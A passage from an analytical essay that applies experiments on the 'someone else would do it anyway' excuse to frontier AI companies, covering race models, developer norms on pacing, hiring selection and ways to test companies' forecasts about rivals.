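The example leaves out considerations on both sides. Delay also postpones benefits, which Amodei expects to include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. And the example counts only the danger from the first model. If every careless release adds its own danger, for example by helping people make weapons, a company that releases a model adds to the harm even when its rival is about to do the same.

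### Comparing the company with the participant

No experiment has reproduced an AI company's position, but several have each varied one feature of it. The table shows how each feature should affect the replacement excuse and which study provides the closest evidence.

| Feature of AI development | Likely effect on the excuse | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Few rivals | Weaker, if one rival cannot easily take over | Bartling and Özdemir; Ziegler and colleagues |
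| Partial and delayed replacement | Weaker | Ziegler and colleagues |
| Uncertain harm | Stronger | Exley |
| Harm that may reach the decision-maker | Weaker, unless replacement is certain | No direct test |
| Decisions by boards and teams | Stronger | Feess and colleagues; Dana and colleagues |
| Public scrutiny | Less harm, but more reason to make excuses | Riehm and colleagues; Foerster and van der Weele |
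| Very large stakes | Stronger, if the cost of breaking a norm does not grow with them | Experiments on prize gaps |

Having one or two possible replacements had no significant effect in Bartling and Özdemir's donation and take games. But the number of rivals matters less when one of them can make all the trades, as in the Amsterdam markets without individual limits. An AI company can also serve many more customers with a model it has already built if it has the computing power. A single capable and willing rival could therefore give a developer nearly as good an excuse as ten would.

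The delay before a rival catches up makes an AI company more like a trader in the Amsterdam markets with individual limits, where each refusal prevented some harm. Those traders held back more than fully replaceable ones did. If developers respond the same way, those with long leads should show more restraint than those with close rivals. But those markets still produced most of the possible harm, so a company may not hold back much even if its refusal would prevent some harm.

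**Uncertain harm.** People in the main experiments knew exactly what their choice could destroy. AI developers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and about whether a pause would prevent one. Exley found that a small risk that a donation would fail deterred people much more when they could have the money themselves. If developers treat doubt the same way, they could give too much weight to a small chance that a pause would fail.

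The harm from AI might also reach the people who decide to build it. An executive who believes that AI could kill everyone has a selfish reason to be careful, which the Bonn participants did not have. In the illustrative model, this fear adds to *c*, the felt cost of the harm. But replacement shrinks this part of *c* too, because an executive who is certain that a rival will build the same system gains no personal safety by stopping, and gives up the profit. Fear for themselves therefore restrains executives only to the extent that they believe their own decision affects the outcome. The experiments do not test this, because the harm in all of them fell on outsiders.

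The chief executive and the officer responsible for Anthropic's policy must propose any change to it, and the board must approve the change in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In principle, several people could therefore stop a harmful change, but experiments by Feess and colleagues and by Dana and colleagues suggest that sharing a decision can make each person feel less guilty, even when each could block it.

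The excuse is also stronger for employees than for their employer, because another engineer could take the employee's place and another company could take the employer's. Suppose an engineer thinks that resigning has a 10% chance of slowing a project, and that slowing the project has a 30% chance of delaying a dangerous capability. By this estimate, resigning has a 3% chance of delaying the capability. A thousand engineers could each make this calculation correctly, even though the project would stop if they all resigned.

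In an experiment by Riehm and colleagues, the threat of punishment by observers kept some traders out of a harmful market. AI companies face scrutiny from journalists, regulators and their own staff. Anthropic, for example, publishes reports on its models' risks with some redactions and shares the full text with at least 200 employees. Scrutiny makes harmful decisions more damaging to a company's reputation, but it also gives the company a reason to explain them. When Foerster and van der Weele made people's choices visible, participants became less likely to say that a donation would do much good. A company's public statements about replaceability may therefore reflect its need for a justification more than its private forecast.

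Nobody has tested the replacement excuse with millions of euros at stake, let alone a company's survival. The illustrative model suggests that larger stakes could change a person's decision. A person offered €10, with a felt cost of €12, a norm cost of €11 and an 80% chance of being replaced, has a reservation price of €13.40 and refuses. If the offer and the felt cost were a million times larger but the norm cost stayed at €11, the reservation price would be about €2.4 million, and the person would accept the €10 million.

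The norm cost would probably rise as well, since people condemn grave harms more strongly than trivial ones, but it may not rise as fast as the profit. In some experiments, people lied or sabotaged one another more as the prize gap widened, which suggests that restraint can weaken at higher stakes. Those stakes were still small, however, and the victims were rivals. The 45 crowd-designed experiments found a small average effect of competition, but they offered even less money, so they do not settle the question.

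### Models and games of an AI race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. A team's safety level *s*, between 0 and 1, is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Each unit of safety reduces the team's progress by one unit, and the team that makes the most progress wins. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

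Suppose two teams know that one is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most *s* − Δ to the follower, while staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower stays behind as long as

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 0.5, the highest safety level the leader can choose without provoking the follower is 0.4. If the lead shrinks to 0.05, that limit falls to 0.1. If the lead stays at 0.2 but the teams dislike losing only half as much (an *e* of 0.25), the limit rises to 0.8.

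As in the example of the pause, a longer lead leaves more room for caution. But the teams in this model cut safety because a cautious leader would lose, and no one makes an excuse or changes their values. A reckless race therefore doesn't prove moral erosion among developers, just as a falling price didn't prove it among the mouse traders. The model also suggests that reducing hostility between companies or countries can do as much for safety as lengthening the leader's lead.

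In the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising, teams act as governments and technology companies in a race to develop AI. Drawing on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) describe AI races as destabilising and stress the role of international cooperation in avoiding catastrophe. Their paper, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, reports recurring patterns rather than comparing randomly assigned conditions, so it cannot show whether players cut safety because they expected others to do so if they didn't, wanted to win or followed the exercise's script.

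An experiment could separate the replacement excuse from the wish to win by assigning leads at random and letting each player trade safety for speed, with any disaster cancelling a real donation. In some games, the rival would be a person who could also cause the disaster, while in others the rival could win the prize but not cause harm. Players could use the replacement excuse only in the first kind of game, but they would have the wish to win in both.

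### Whether there is a norm against racing

Bartling and Özdemir's results are consistent with the idea that a clear norm limits the replacement excuse, so it matters whether developers share a norm against racing. The best evidence of their views is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July 2026 statement by employees of frontier AI companies. Stan (2026) reported the early signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The statement later reached 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

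The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It also says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. So the statement supports slowing down together, but it does not call it wrong for an individual company to keep going, and the pressure it describes gives the company a reason to do so.

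Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A new employee who reads this learns that colleagues worry about the race and expect everyone to continue. In Krupka and Weber's terms, knowing that colleagues worry might make the employee more reluctant to break a norm, while knowing that they expect everyone to continue makes being replaced seem more likely.

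The signatures do not measure how common these views are, because employees chose whether to sign. A researcher could measure the norm directly by describing to employees a company that keeps training a risky model because its rival has not stopped, and paying them to guess how most of their colleagues would rate the company's conduct.

In a survey that Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project published in September 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development. But the question was about what the government should do, and people can want rules for everybody without blaming a company that races while there are none.

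Developers seem to share a conditional norm that each should slow down if the others do. Some of Riehm and colleagues' participants had the same attitude, and most of them stayed out of the market because a majority of all participants refused to trade whatever anyone else did.

AI companies might lack such a core. Suppose that, of four companies, two would pause if at least one other company did, a third would pause if two others did, and the fourth would pause only if all three others did. If each waits for the others, none pauses. But if one of the first two pauses without waiting, the other joins it, then the third company and then the fourth, even though no company's preferences have changed.

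This is a disadvantage of replacing an unconditional promise with a conditional one, even if the company would have gained little by keeping its promise alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge could make the first move less risky, but a developer would still have to go first. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic did not follow, though it may have judged its own models safe enough to continue.

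### Who chooses to work on frontier AI

Experimenters assign participants to conditions at random, whereas AI developers choose their jobs. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2020), in *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work*, used surveys, labour-market records and a laboratory experiment to study who accepts work that many people consider immoral. They found that such work pays more, and that people who least mind acting immorally are more likely to take it in the laboratory. The same people also had a relative preference for real jobs that others consider immoral.

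If AI work followed this pattern, the people with the strongest objections would stay away or leave, and high pay would attract those who object least. An experiment with ordinary students would then overstate the scruples of the people who make decisions at AI companies. As in market selection, a company could become less cautious without anyone changing their mind.

But people disagree about whether building AI is immoral, and some join the field because they want to make it safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking himself "whether to work in the field at all" and answering, in part, that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. Someone who thinks this way may have stronger scruples than average.

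Staff may therefore differ from the public more in their beliefs about replacement than in their scruples. Two people might be equally worried about AI, but one turns down a job at a company because she thinks its decision to stop would prevent most of the danger. The other accepts because he thinks rivals would build the same models with less care. After years of hiring, most people in the company will believe the replacement argument, even if nobody adopted it to excuse themselves. They will hear it from colleagues they respect and seldom meet anyone who rejects it. In Bénabou and colleagues' model, this kind of separation makes beliefs diverge.

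In the Amsterdam markets, even groups without any unusually unscrupulous members made almost every possible trade, which is a reason not to rely too much on recruiting scrupulous people. If an AI company is fully replaceable, its employees' scruples may have little effect on the outcome. They are more likely to matter when the company has a lead over its competitors and can give some of it up.

### When the forecast is true

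A developer who says that rivals would carry on anyway may be right, just as the excuse was true for everyone who took the money in the Bonn charity groups. A person's motive for believing this forecast doesn't make it false. Judging it requires evidence about the capabilities, plans and resources of competing companies, which experiments on excuses don't provide.

The Bonn participants underestimated how replaceable they were, and outsiders with nothing to excuse gave similar estimates, so the experiments don't show that people generally exaggerate their replaceability. This is only partly reassuring about AI executives, who have much more at stake and more time to persuade themselves. As a similar check, independent forecasters could estimate a company's lead and how careful its rivals are before the company uses either to justify a decision.

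A forecast can also be self-fulfilling. Falk and Szech estimate that groups of three could settle at either low or high harm, depending on what members expected of one another. The frontier AI industry has only a few companies, so it may be closer to a group of three than to a market with thousands of traders. Each company could be right that the others will race if it stops, yet all of them could be better off if they expected one another to wait.

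An agreement of the kind Altman and Brockman propose would try to make each company pivotal, as the trading limits did for traders in Amsterdam. If each company's compliance depended on that of the rest, a company that broke the agreement would restart the race. For this to work, companies would need to detect violations and trust that others will respond. Nearly every capable developer would also need to join, because one outsider with enough computing power could make the replacement argument true again.

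The critic Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei called for a slower race. A leader may want rules because it is worried about safety, because the rules would protect its lead, or both. Karpf adds that Altman and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, also responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, and that rivals that were behind had less to gain from keeping the companies in their existing order.

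Support for common rules is still informative, because a company that sees its rivals as the only obstacle to caution should welcome rules that bind them all. Such support can't be taken for granted, since Holzmann's replaceable customers were no more supportive of a carbon price than the others. But a proposal with no first limit and no enforcer is weaker evidence, because it is easy to make.

A better test is whether a company changes its conduct when its forecast of what rivals will do changes. A company that goes ahead only because others would do the same harm should become more cautious as its lead grows, and should slow down once rivals have demonstrably done so. A company that uses the argument as an excuse will find a new reason to continue. Anthropic's policy commits it to delay in both situations, so outsiders can apply this test if they can find out how large its lead is and how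 safe its rivals are.
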